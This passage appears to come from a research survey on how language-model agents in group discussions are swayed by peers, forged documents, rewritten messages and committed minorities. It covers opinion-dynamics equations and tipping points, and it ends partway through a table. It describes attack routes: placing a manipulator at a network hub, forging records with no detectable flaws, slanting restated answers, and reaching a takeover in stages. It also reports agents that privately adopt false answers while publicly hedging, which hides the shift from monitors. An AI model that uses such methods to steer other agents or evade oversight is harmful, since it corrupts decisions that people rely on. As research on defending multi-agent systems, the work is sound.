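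Yao and colleagues tested the cause more directly by changing the agents' instructions. They wrote eight personas, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that values harmony above accuracy. Groups of only peacemakers did worst. The best groups mixed the two types, presumably because one agent has to defend a correct answer and another has to be willing to adopt it. When a judge made the final decision, the judge's persona made little difference.

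Wu and colleagues similarly found that agents solving logic puzzles tended to follow the majority. Agents corrected their own mistakes less often when most of the group shared them. But agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time.

### Agents that were right before the exchange

Overall accuracy stays the same if five agents are talked out of the right answer and five others are talked into it, so it can hide a good deal of persuasion. Wang and Mannby avoided this problem by counting only agents that had answered correctly before they met another agent. They wrote short fictional passages, so that no model could know the answers from training, and asked 180 questions about them. After the model answered, they removed the passage and added a message that contradicted the answer. In the control, they removed the passage but added no contradiction.

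The table gives the number of right answers, out of 180, that became wrong. In the last column, the passage stayed in view while an expert made the false claim and cited a source for it.

| Model | No contradiction | Peer's claim | Expert's claim | Expert's cited claim, passage in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 105 | 180 | 179 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 175 | 170 | 90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33 | 78 | 176 | 0 |
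| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 133 | 168 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 82 | 118 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Llama gave up all 180 of its right answers after a peer contradicted it, but it also gave up 105 in the control, where no peer contradicted it, so the peer's claim explains at most 75 of the losses. GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku lost no answers in the control, so the peer's claim explains all of their losses. Opus 4.6 lost fewer answers after a peer's claim than in the control. Being contradicted may have made it hold on to its answers more firmly, though the study does not test this.

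Calling the speaker an expert had a large effect on GPT-4o mini and a smaller one on GPT-5.5, which had ignored ordinary peers completely. Keeping the passage in view mattered more than either the speaker or the model. When the passage stayed in view, only GPT-3.5 changed any answers, out of 13 models tested. Many agents apparently gave in because they could no longer check the claim against the passage. An aggregator that reads only restatements can never make that check. In a related test, five aggregators, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, repeated a misled worker's error in 751 of 757 trials.

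### Was the agent convinced?

An agent's explanation for changing its answer is weak evidence of what caused the change. Batra and colleagues made agents choose an answer after reading their peers' messages but before writing any reasoning. When agents ended up changing their original answer, this early choice already matched the new answer in 65.4% of cases for Qwen, 52.4% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma. When agents reconsidered without peers, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. So in about half or more of the changes made with peers, the written reasoning seems to have justified a choice the model was already inclined to make.

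The models Hu and Qu tested behaved similarly. When an unattributed line changed their answers, they usually explained the change with facts about the question and did not mention the line. They also gave their new wrong answers an average probability of 0.92, so checking for low confidence would not have exposed the problem.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined a model's internal activity using questions with an unstated intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, for example, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. The agent first answered "Madrid" alone, then answered again after three scripted peers said "Rome". Nobody mentioned Spain. If the agent switched to "Rome" but its internal activity still pointed to Spain, it had kept the premise behind its first answer.

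To detect this, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, which uses a model's activity partway through its computation to estimate which words it is poised to output. They measured how often "Spain" was among the top 100 words and subtracted the rate for an unrelated country, so a score of zero means no sign of the original premise.

| Model | Gave in | Score, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score, earlier answer hidden |
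|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Agents that gave in still showed signs of their original premise in three of the four models, and in all four when the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer. Hiding it also made Qwen3.5-4B give in eleven times as often. A system that replaces B's answer with A's revision might remove text that would have helped B resist.

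A model can retain a premise without believing it. The signal for Spain may appear simply because the question mentions the Sagrada Familia. Ni and Zou found better evidence in the two Qwen models by artificially strengthening the signal for the original country. In the setting that worked best, this brought back the original answer 41% of the time in the smaller model and 19% in the larger, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened the signal for an unrelated country. The same intervention had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

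A low score is even less informative. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer whatever they believed, the score fell to between 0.00 and 0.04 in three of the models. Those agents were only following orders, so the missing premise did not show that anyone had persuaded them.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found a gap in the other direction. Ten agents discussed a factual question, and up to three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each honest agent for its answer. With three dishonest agents, the honest ones gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When they held it privately without endorsing it, they mostly ignored the claim in the discussion or hedged. Someone who monitored only the discussion would therefore have missed most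 of the turns in which an honest agent had adopted the false answer.

The private question asked agents to use both their own knowledge and the discussion, so they might have been reporting what the group thought. To check, Huang and colleagues asked agents again for their own view. Agents kept 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the true answer in 9.1% of cases.

This is good evidence that the agents would act on the false answer if asked at that moment, but weaker evidence of a lasting change, because the recent discussion was still in their input. Before any discussion, the same models gave the false answer only 0.2% of the time, and nothing in the experiment altered the models. A language model labelled the public messages and may have missed some implicit endorsements.

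The two studies fit an old distinction in social psychology. Majorities tend to produce public agreement without private change, while persistent minorities change private judgements more than public ones. Ni and Zou's agents faced a unanimous group, and Huang and colleagues' agents faced at most three dissenters out of ten. But the studies also measured different things. An agent could give a false answer in private and still carry traces of the true premise, so neither method can replace the other.

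### Does stronger reasoning protect a model?

Several results suggest that stronger models, and models that reason at length, are harder to sway. GPT-4o resisted the adversary that misled GPT-3.5, and GPT-5.5 ignored peers that had swayed older models. Wu and colleagues found that stronger agents were better at recognising and following good arguments, while weaker ones were more likely to defer to the group. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) had pairs of models try to persuade each other and found that weaker models were easier to persuade, while reasoning at length before replying generally made a model more resistant. In *CRAwDAD*, when two reasoning models disagreed, they corrected far more errors than they introduced.

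By contrast, among the three Qwen models that Hu and Qu tested, the larger ones gave up right answers more often. In Ni and Zou's main test, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen gave in much more often than the 4-billion one, although the order reversed when the researchers hid the earlier answers. Knowing a fact didn't guarantee that a model would stick to it, either. Huang and colleagues compared two models that each knew 85% of the facts in one set of questions. After a discussion with three dishonest agents, Hy3 gave the false answer on 25% of the facts it had known, and GPT-OSS-120B did so on 80%.

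Some of this disagreement comes from comparing different models and tasks, but Wang and Mannby's tests of 18 models suggest a more useful explanation. They measured how often each model gave up a right answer after a peer's bare claim, and how often it did so after reading a forged document:

| Model | Peer's bare claim | Forged document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% |
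| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 8% |

The rank correlation between the two columns across all 18 models was −0.76, so the models that best resisted peers tended to accept documents most readily. Newer models seem to have learned to trust records more than another agent's word. This is usually the right policy, but someone who forges a record can exploit it.

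Strong models could still catch a forgery that had detectable flaws. Claude Opus 5 searched files containing a genuine record and a forged note presented as a reinterpretation of it. The note was dated before the record and lacked a reference number that every genuine record had. Opus 5 accepted the note in only 1 of 180 trials. With a forged correction notice that had the same two flaws, it gave the wrong answer in 31 trials. With the flaws removed from the notice, that number rose to 175.

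Agent A's revision has no such flaws. Its figures match the trial, it keeps B's caveat, and it looks more like a report than a bare opinion. So a strong model might dismiss a message containing only "B recommends adoption" but still accept the full revision. No one has tested this with slanted but accurate text, and a model that reasons well might notice that a result possibly due to chance is a poor basis for "adopt it unless someone objects".

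## How a minority position spreads through a discussion

An agent that accepts a slanted answer also passes it on, because other agents read its new answer in the next round. A committed agent, which promotes one position in every round whatever it reads, can therefore influence agents through others even when its own arguments did not convince them. How far its position spreads depends on how firmly the honest agents hold their first opinions, whose messages they read, and how much attention they give to each. A model from the social sciences combines these factors in one equation.

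### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the model in 1990 to describe how people in a group change their opinions. It represents an opinion as a number. In the example of the two text-extraction systems, 0 could stand for certainty that the company should wait, and 1 for certainty that it should adopt the new system. If $x_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion in round $t$, then

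$$x_i(t+1) = s\,x_i(0) + (1-s)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t),$$

where $s$ is the agent's stubbornness and $w_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that it gives to agent $j$. Each agent's shares add up to 1.

The agent's next opinion is a mixture of its first opinion and the average of what it has just read. If $s$ is 0.5, the first opinion makes up half of every later one. A committed agent has $s = 1$ and never changes its opinion. An agent with $s = 0$ gives no weight to its first opinion and adopts the average, as in an older model by Morris DeGroot.

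According to *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), opinions settle as long as at least one agent is somewhat stubborn and any two agents can influence each other, directly or through others. Each settled opinion is then a weighted average of the agents' starting opinions, so no agent can end up outside the range of those starting opinions.

### One committed agent and three honest ones

Suppose three honest agents start at 0, a committed agent stays at 1, and each honest agent gives equal attention to the other three. This is an illustration and not a description of any experiment. The honest agents all move together, so in a settled state their common opinion $x$ must satisfy

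$$x = (1-s)\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}x\right), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x = \frac{1-s}{1+2s}.$$

With a stubbornness of 0.5, the honest agents go from 0 to 0.17, 0.22 and 0.24 in the first three rounds and settle at 0.25. With a stubbornness of 0.25, they settle at 0.5. Agents with no stubbornness end at 1, because they give no weight to their starting position.

Part of this shift comes from honest agents repeating to each other what they took from the committed agent. If each had kept reading its honest peers' original answers, the more stubborn agents would have stopped at 0.17 and the less stubborn ones at 0.25. The repetition accounts for a third of the shift among the more stubborn agents and half among the less stubborn ones.

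The equation applies equally whether the minority is right or wrong. If the committed agent had found a real mistake in everyone else's reasoning, the other agents' stubbornness would slow their move to its position by exactly as much. A developer who makes agents more stubborn to protect them from manipulation also makes them slower to learn from a peer that is right.

### What rewriting adds

Now suppose that one of the two honest messages each agent reads has been rewritten to say 1, in every round. The honest agent still gives that message a third of its attention, but two thirds of what it reads now favours adoption. The settled opinion becomes

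$$x = (1-s)\left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}x\right), \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \frac{2(1-s)}{2+s}.$$

Part of this effect comes from losing an honest message, as in the vote described earlier. To separate that part, the table includes a case in which the honest message is missing and the agent divides its attention equally between the other two.

| | Nothing changed | One honest message deleted | One honest message rewritten |
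|---|---|---|---|
| Settled opinion if $s = 0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Settled opinion if $s = 0.25$ | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Honest agents pass 0.5 if $s$ is below | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The last row shows why rewriting lets a minority prevail over more stubborn agents. A stubborn agent gives less weight to what it reads, so the messages have to lean further towards adoption to bring it past the halfway point. At a stubbornness of 0.3, for example, one committed voice out of three is not enough, but two are. Over half of the increase comes from the deletion alone, because an honest peer that still says "wait" does much to offset the push towards adoption.

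Rewriting has its largest relative effect in the first round, when it exactly doubles the movement towards adoption, whatever the stubbornness. The relative effect then shrinks because the later honest messages it replaces would have carried some of the slant anyway. Many debates last only two or three rounds. With a stubbornness of 0.25, the honest agents are at 0.38 after two rounds without rewriting and at 0.63 with it.

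Rewriting the messages that every honest agent receives may seem unrealistic, but a reviser could instead rewrite only Agent B's answer and show it to the other two, while B reads their real answers. With a stubbornness of 0.5, the other two would still settle at 0.40, and B would settle at 0.30 because the false version of its answer had slanted the honest answers it read.

### How well the equation fits real agents

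Language models exchange paragraphs, so they may not behave like a formula for averaging numbers. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested whether they do in groups of four to eight agents, one of which defended a wrong answer. The agents answered 200 multiple-choice questions, 100 on common sense and 100 on which software tool suited a request. They answered each question alone, then discussed it for ten rounds, giving a probability for each option in every round. The researchers then fitted the formula to these probabilities, adding a term for agents that cling to their current opinion as well as to their first one.

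The fit was close for five of the six models and looser for Ministral 3 14B, the smallest. $R^2$, where 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means no better than always guessing the average, ranged from 0.85 for Ministral to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers fitted only the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, the range was 0.77 to 0.97.

This was a fairly easy test of the equation, though. The agents' instructions described how readily to change their minds and sometimes suggested how far to shift their probabilities, which comes close to assigning each agent a value of $s$. Discussions also usually settled within ten rounds, after which even a prediction of no change scores well.

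### When one agent can take over

Abedini and colleagues say that an attacker has taken over when its starting opinion accounts for more than half of the group's average final opinion. They write $\psi$ for the share of an agent's settled opinion that comes from its peers, which is simply $1-s$ in the equation above. If $N$ agents all read each other and the honest ones give the attacker a share $w_a$ of their attention, the attacker takes over when

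$$w_a > \frac{N-2}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\psi}{\psi}.$$

In a star-shaped network, the outer agents communicate only with a central one, the hub. If the attacker is the hub, it takes over when

$$\psi > \frac{N-2}{2(N-1)}.$$

The attention share $w_a$ does not appear in the second condition because the outer agents read nobody else. The hub has no competition.

With six agents and equal attention, an attacker at the hub of a star takes over if the honest agents' stubbornness is below 0.60. The threshold drops to 0.23 if everyone reads everyone, and to 0.13 if the attacker is on the outside of the star. These thresholds slightly overstate the attacker's influence on the honest agents, because the group's average includes the attacker's own opinion. When everyone reads everyone, the average of the honest agents alone passes one half only if their stubbornness is below 0.17.

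The experiments produced the same order. Here the attack success rate is the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions the honest agents all got right without an attacker. The table averages it over both sets of questions and four combinations of instructions to the honest agents, in groups of six:

| Model | Attacker at the hub | Everyone reads everyone | Attacker on the outside |
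|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 66% | 43% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 9% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 33% | 24% | 13% |

These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and several are small versions. For GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker's place in the network mattered more than which of the two models was used. Both would look safe in a test where every agent reads every other agent, but more than half of their honest agents gave in when the attacker was at the hub.

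An agent that restates every message is a hub, even if its role gives it no opinion. The equation explains why adding honest agents does little to limit its influence. When all agents read each other and divide their attention equally, a lone attacker's share of the group's opinion shrinks towards zero as the group grows. A hub's share shrinks only towards $\psi$, because new agents, like the existing ones, read only the hub. In the experiments, going from four agents to eight generally lowered the attack success rate, but lowered it least when the attacker was the hub.

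In one published discussion, an attacker on the outside quickly reached everyone through an honest hub. The user wanted to send a text message and check an account balance, and all five honest agents first chose a tool with "SMS" in its name. The attacker argued that the obvious name was a trap and that an unrelated-sounding tool, "petFood", was the real messaging service. The hub switched after one round, the other four honest agents switched in the next, and none switched back. Near the end, one honest agent cited staying in line with the group as a reason for its choice.

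The hub's switch also shows how uneven attention can be. It put a probability of 0.8 on the wrong tool after reading one message for it and four against. If it had given its five neighbours equal attention, and each honest one had put 0.1 on the wrong tool, its probability would have been at most 0.28 under the equation. To reach 0.8, it must have given the attacker more than three quarters of its attention. The claim about "petFood" was false, but the first part of the argument was framing, because it presented the tool's obvious name, which everyone could see, as a reason for suspicion.

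Some results contradict the equation, which predicts that more openness always helps a lone attacker when honest agents start out right. When every agent read every other agent, GPT-5 mini agents told to be highly agreeable gave in 2.5% of the time, while those told to be moderately agreeable gave in 15.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same reversal, at 4.5% and 13.8%. (The paper's caption calls this trait stubbornness, but the instructions and the attacker's settings indicate that it is agreeableness.) Perhaps highly agreeable agents followed the honest majority, while moderately agreeable ones were more willing to consider an unusual argument. The highly agreeable agents of both models gave in far more often when an attacker was at the hub and they could see no honest majority.

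### What makes an agent influential

The attacker's success depends heavily on how much attention it gets, but the equation doesn't explain why agents pay more attention to one peer than to another. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in discussions without an attacker. Five agents running on GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two older Qwen2.5 models discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds. In some runs, the researchers gave the agents different roles, such as doctor or careless student, or different styles, such as concise or emotional.

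They fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen equation to each discussion and defined an agent's influence as the weight of its first opinion in the group's final average. An agent's confidence depends on how it first spread its probabilities over the $d$ options:

$$C = 1 + \frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{c=1}^{d} p_c \log p_c.$$

This is 1 if the agent puts everything on one option and 0 if it considers all of them equally likely.

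A few agents usually dominated each discussion, but influence changed from question to question. The researchers therefore compare a discussion to a mixture of experts, a system that sends each question to whichever specialist suits it. The dominant agents tended to be confident, and their confidence relative to the others mattered more than its absolute level. Agents that already agreed with the group's first answer also changed their minds less. Using these and a few other features, a statistical model predicted whether an agent would be the most influential with about 90% accuracy.

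Agents that knew the right answer tended to have more influence, but influence was more closely linked to stubbornness than to knowledge. The link with stubbornness is partly built into the fitted equation, where an agent with no stubbornness abandons its first opinion completely, so that opinion can't have any weight in the final result. The link between confidence and influence is more informative, because the researchers measured confidence before the discussion began.

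The agents did not see each other's probabilities, so they presumably judged confidence from the text. An agent's role changed how much influence it had, which fits this explanation. A reviser could exploit this by removing a peer's hedges or moving its caveats to the end. These edits might increase the peer's influence without changing its recommendation, though the study did not test this.

Following the most confident agent can be sensible when everyone is honest. Bause and colleagues work out an idealised case in which exactly one agent knows the answer to each question and the others guess. Let $p$ be the probability that the knowledgeable agent puts on the right answer, $u$ the probability that a guesser does, and $q$ the average over the whole group. Judged by squared error, following one agent beats averaging everyone if the group picks a guesser less often than

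$$\delta = \frac{(1-q)^2-(1-p)^2}{(1-u)^2-(1-p)^2}.$$

With five agents, four options and a knowledgeable agent that is 90% sure, $q$ is 0.38 and $\delta$ is about 0.68. The group could follow the wrong agent two times out of three and still do slightly better than by averaging. But this assumes that the wrong agent is only guessing. A committed agent that always sounds the most confident would attract attention on every question and use it to promote a wrong answer.

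### Adopting the minority's wording

A minority can also change how the others write, even if it doesn't change what they recommend. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) measured both effects in groups of 50 agents running on one small Llama model. Up to ten of the agents were biased, meaning they always gave a policy the highest rating on a scale from −2 to +2. The neutral agents started at −1, 0 or +1. In each of ten rounds, all agents read one another's ratings and justifications, and the neutral agents could change their ratings by one step.

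The table shows how far the average neutral agent moved towards the biased agents' position. The second column gives the researchers' results for the Friedkin-Johnsen equation with a stubbornness of 0.5.

| Biased agents | Equation | AI safety rules | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
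| 6 | 0.37 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

On three topics, the neutral agents shifted considerably with no biased agents present, so the model already leaned towards those policies. Two biased agents made no clear difference on climate, and the shift was smaller than with none. The results for AI safety rules are the easiest to interpret because the neutral agents hardly shifted without biased agents. Ten biased agents, a fifth of the group, moved them three quarters of the way to the extreme.

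Berjawi and colleagues conclude that discussion in language makes a group more susceptible to a minority than the equation predicts. However, they chose the stubbornness value of 0.5 rather than estimating it from the agents. A stubbornness of about 0.05 would reproduce the shift of 1.49 on AI safety rules after ten rounds. With two biased agents, the same value would predict a shift of about 0.53, twice the actual shift. Matching the actual shift requires a stubbornness of about 0.2. So the agents behaved as if they became less stubborn when more peers disagreed with them. A fixed value of $s$ can't capture this change, which would also make the effect of a small minority a poor guide to the effect of a larger one.

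To compare wording, the researchers turned each justification into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the neutral agents' lists were to the biased agents'. The similarity rose steadily with the number of biased agents and was already substantial in some groups where opinions had moved only moderately. The researchers conclude that neutral agents adopted the minority's rhetoric more than its position.

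"Greater" is hard to interpret precisely here, because a similarity score and a shift in ratings have no common unit. Agents that have come to agree will also write similar justifications, so some of the similarity must reflect their opinions. The baseline is also unclear, because the paper's formula compares neutral agents' texts with biased agents' texts, yet the paper reports low similarity for groups that had no biased agents.

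The differences between topics are better evidence that wording and position can change independently. With many biased agents, texts were most similar on AI safety rules, where opinions moved least, and least similar on climate action, where opinions moved most. But texts about AI regulation may simply resemble each other more than texts about climate do, which could also explain this pattern.

The researchers measured similarity only in the final round, so the finding does not show whether agents adopted the rhetoric before the position. They note that testing the order would require following each agent from round to round. If agents did change their wording first, that change could serve as an early warning.

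If a slant spread to agents' wording but not their positions, it would still matter, because many systems use both. Suppose that after several rounds Agent B and two other honest agents still recommend waiting, but all three now begin with the news that the new system halved failures and mention the small sample last. The vote would be three to one for waiting, and anyone monitoring the votes would conclude that the committed agent had failed. But an aggregator that reads the four answers would find the case for adoption at the top of every one. Nobody has tested whether the aggregator would follow the recommendations or the emphasis.

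Berjawi and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that someone who reads only the text would overestimate how much the agents agree, because their language has become more uniform than their opinions. Huang and colleagues found honest agents that privately accepted a false answer without endorsing it in public. Together, the studies suggest that votes, public text and private answers can give different impressions of how far a position has spread.

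### What a single number leaves out

The Friedkin-Johnsen equation can't represent this kind of slant because it reduces each message to one number. "Wait, because the gap may be due to chance" and "The new system halved failures, but wait" could both count as 0.2, even though the next reader might respond to them very differently. A fitted model can account for that difference only by changing an attention share or a stubbornness value, which would make a change in the text look like a change in the agents.

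Turning an opinion into text and back can also distort it. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), two GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, Llama 4 Scout shifted them all downwards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly amplified the negative ones. In groups whose agents were not anchored to their first opinions, lopsided distortions built up into a confident consensus on the wrong value, even without a committed agent. Anchoring agents to their first opinions offset most of the distortion.

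A more basic problem is that agents' actual opinions sometimes move outside their starting range, which the equation rules out. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. Each agent read one neighbour's answer per round, for five rounds. In one discussion, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, climbed from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's starting value. With Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, at least one agent exceeded the highest starting value by more than 0.10 in 77% of 30 runs. This happened in 23% of runs with Qwen3-32B and 27% with GPT-OSS-20B.

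The results depend heavily on the threshold of 0.10. With a threshold of 0.02, all three models left the range in about 75% of runs. This is not very surprising, because the agents' answers vary somewhat at random and the researchers compared the highest of 15 later values with the highest of only three starting ones.

Pokharel and Dantu explain the larger excursions with a "hidden anchor", an internal belief that keeps pulling an agent towards it and may differ from the agent's first answer. They add it to the averaging rule as

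$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \alpha\sum_j \bigl(x_j(t)-x_i(t)\bigr) + \beta_i\bigl(b_i - x_i(t)\bigr),$$

where the sum covers the agents that $i$ reads, $b_i$ is the hidden anchor, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_i$ are the strengths of the two pulls. If $b_i$ equals the agent's first opinion, this is a form of the Friedkin-Johnsen model again.

An equation with more adjustable values will almost always fit past data better, so the useful test was to fit each equation to two runs of a case and predict a third. For Llama, the hidden-anchor model had an average $R^2$ of 0.44, against 0.04 for Friedkin-Johnsen. For Qwen, the two were about equal, at 0.08 and 0.10. For GPT-OSS, the hidden anchors made predictions much worse, scoring −0.94 against 0.12. As Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge, their positive result comes from only one language model, and they inferred the anchors from the agents' answers without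 finding them inside the model.

Agents could also move outside the range of their starting estimates without any hidden belief. Suppose two doctors are undecided between two diagnoses, and each sees a different test result that alone makes the first diagnosis 60% likely. If the tests are independent, the two results together make it about 69% likely, so both doctors should become more confident when they share them. If they averaged their estimates instead, they would stay at 60%. Agents that read the same list of symptoms have less reason to become more confident when they agree, but they may still treat a peer's similar answer as new evidence.

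Pokharel and Dantu's low scores for Friedkin-Johnsen measure something different from the close fit that Abedini and colleagues found. Abedini and colleagues scored the opinions themselves, which often stay nearly the same from one round to the next. Pokharel and Dantu scored the *changes* between rounds and tried to predict a separate run, which is much harder. Their groups also had no attacker, whose steady pull makes a discussion more predictable. Bause and colleagues also report a good fit, but their agents reached consensus more often than the equation suggests for agents with any real stubbornness.

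The equation is therefore more reliable for comparing arrangements, such as an attacker at the hub and one on the outside, than for predicting where a particular discussion will end. In the four-agent illustration, no agent could leave the range because the committed agent was already at 1. A careful manipulator might promote a milder position, such as 0.7, to avoid attracting attention. Under the equation, no honest agent that starts below 0.7 could then end above it, but the Llama results suggest that some might.

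## Forecasting and reversing a minority's takeover

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the shift in honest agents' opinions grows gradually with the size of the committed minority. A group that has settled on a convention may instead barely respond to a few committed agents, then switch completely when one more joins them. The share of committed agents at which this happens is the group's critical minority, or tipping point. A developer who knew that share could judge how many compromised agents the group can withstand. It would also help to know whether the group switches back once those agents are gone.

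### Why a convention can tip

Suppose agents meet in random pairs, and each pair tries to use the same word for an object. Everyone uses an old word until some committed agents start using a new one. Each ordinary agent remembers its last five partners and uses whichever word most of them used. If $c$ is the share of committed agents and $q$ the share of all agents using the new word, a settled state has to satisfy

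$$q = c + (1-c)\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}q^k(1-q)^{5-k}.$$

The sum is the chance that at least three of five remembered partners used the new word. If 10% of the agents are committed, this rarely happens, and only about 1% of the ordinary agents use the new word at any time. If 20% are committed, enough ordinary agents switch that the word becomes more common, which leads others to switch, until everyone uses it. The tipping point in this illustration is about 17%.

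*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) found a similar threshold among people. The researchers put 194 volunteers into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs named a face in a picture, earning money if they chose the same name and losing money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added members who insisted on another. Minorities of 25% to 31% won over most of the other members, but when the minority was 21% or less, only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end.

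In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between a failed takeover and a successful one. But ten groups are too few to determine the threshold exactly, and Centola and colleagues don't expect it to be 25% everywhere. In their theoretical model, the threshold is lower when people remember fewer encounters.

### Naming games with language models

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention among language models depends so much on the model and the words that no single figure is useful. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 or 48 agents, running on models from 2023 and 2024, choose between two letters, with points for matching a partner. The share needed ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, a majority. Groups running on Llama 3.1 70B abandoned one of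 the letters without any committed agents. These agents had shown no clear preference between the letters on their first move, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed this weakness.

The threshold can also depend on the direction of the change. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) calculated thresholds for pairs of words in four small or older models. In one model, a distilled DeepSeek, committed agents making up 3% of a group could move it from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. A group that easily resists one attack may therefore be very vulnerable to another.

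An attacker can sometimes exploit this by working in stages. In one case that Flint and colleagues describe for groups of Qwen agents, switching a group directly took a committed share of 17%, but 14% was enough if the committed agents briefly promoted a third word before changing to their real target. In the example of the two text-extraction systems, an agent could similarly argue for a paid pilot before arguing for adoption. However, fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word needed a smaller total committed share than the direct route. The words also had no consequences, whereas a pilot could produce new evidence.

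Some committed minorities prevent agreement without winning the group over, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants to delay a decision. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of the agents stubborn hardly moved the group's average opinion, but the share of groups running on a 3-billion-parameter model that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. Three other small models showed the same pattern.

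These thresholds are hard to compare because researchers define a switch in different ways. Centola and colleagues required more than half of the ordinary members to adopt the new name. Flint Ashery and colleagues required 95% of recent encounters to match, mostly within 30 rounds. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), the threshold is the smallest minority share that switches the group in half of the runs.

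### Groups of mixed models

Each of these groups consisted of copies of one model, but developers often combine a strong model with cheaper ones. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied mixed groups without any committed agents. One group, for example, had eight agents on each of Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard, and its memory was initially filled with a meaningless five-letter label specific to its model.

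In all seven families of models, the strongest model's label won most often. When equal numbers of two models took part, the larger model's label won between 67% and 83% of the time, depending on the family. Three models of similar size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of their games, which is much closer to an even split.

Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to larger models repeating the most common label in their memory more consistently. Larger models therefore keep their own label for longer, and smaller models encounter it more often. If the same happens with real answers, a slant from a system's strongest model would have an advantage over other slants before anyone weighed the reasons for it. The experiment can't establish that, because no label was better than another and the agents exchanged no arguments.

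### A forecast from honest behaviour

Since the threshold varies so much, a useful forecast has to start from the particular group. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues showed in 2021 that measurable features of a human group predict where it will tip. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) measured how honest AI agents influenced each other, then predicted how far committed agents would shift the group's average choice.

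Their 12 agents, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, play security analysts who either escalate an alert for human review or dismiss it. Each round consists of 12 encounters between random pairs. Each agent chooses before seeing its partner's choice, then stores the encounter in a memory that holds only the last five. Under their instructions, agents earn 100 points for matching a partner and lose 50 for differing. After 15 rounds with only honest agents, the researchers replace some of them with committed agents that always dismiss the alert. In the main forecasts, the committed agents also give a fixed, expert-sounding reason, while the honest agents' reasons stay hidden.

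The two alerts that matter most here both describe a data transfer that looks like an approved backup. In the missing-line alert, one minor log entry is absent. In the completed-log alert, that entry has arrived and matches the rest. An agent deciding alone dismissed the missing-line alert with probability 0.39 and the completed-log alert with probability 0.35, but the averages in honest groups were about 0.26 and 0.54. Interaction made the judgements of the two alerts diverge, so testing a single agent would have predicted the groups' decisions poorly.

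The forecast therefore uses records of honest groups. Let $g(d)$ be the average probability that an honest agent dismisses the alert when $d$ of its last five partners dismissed it. For the missing-line alert, the values were:

| Remembered dismissals, $d$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
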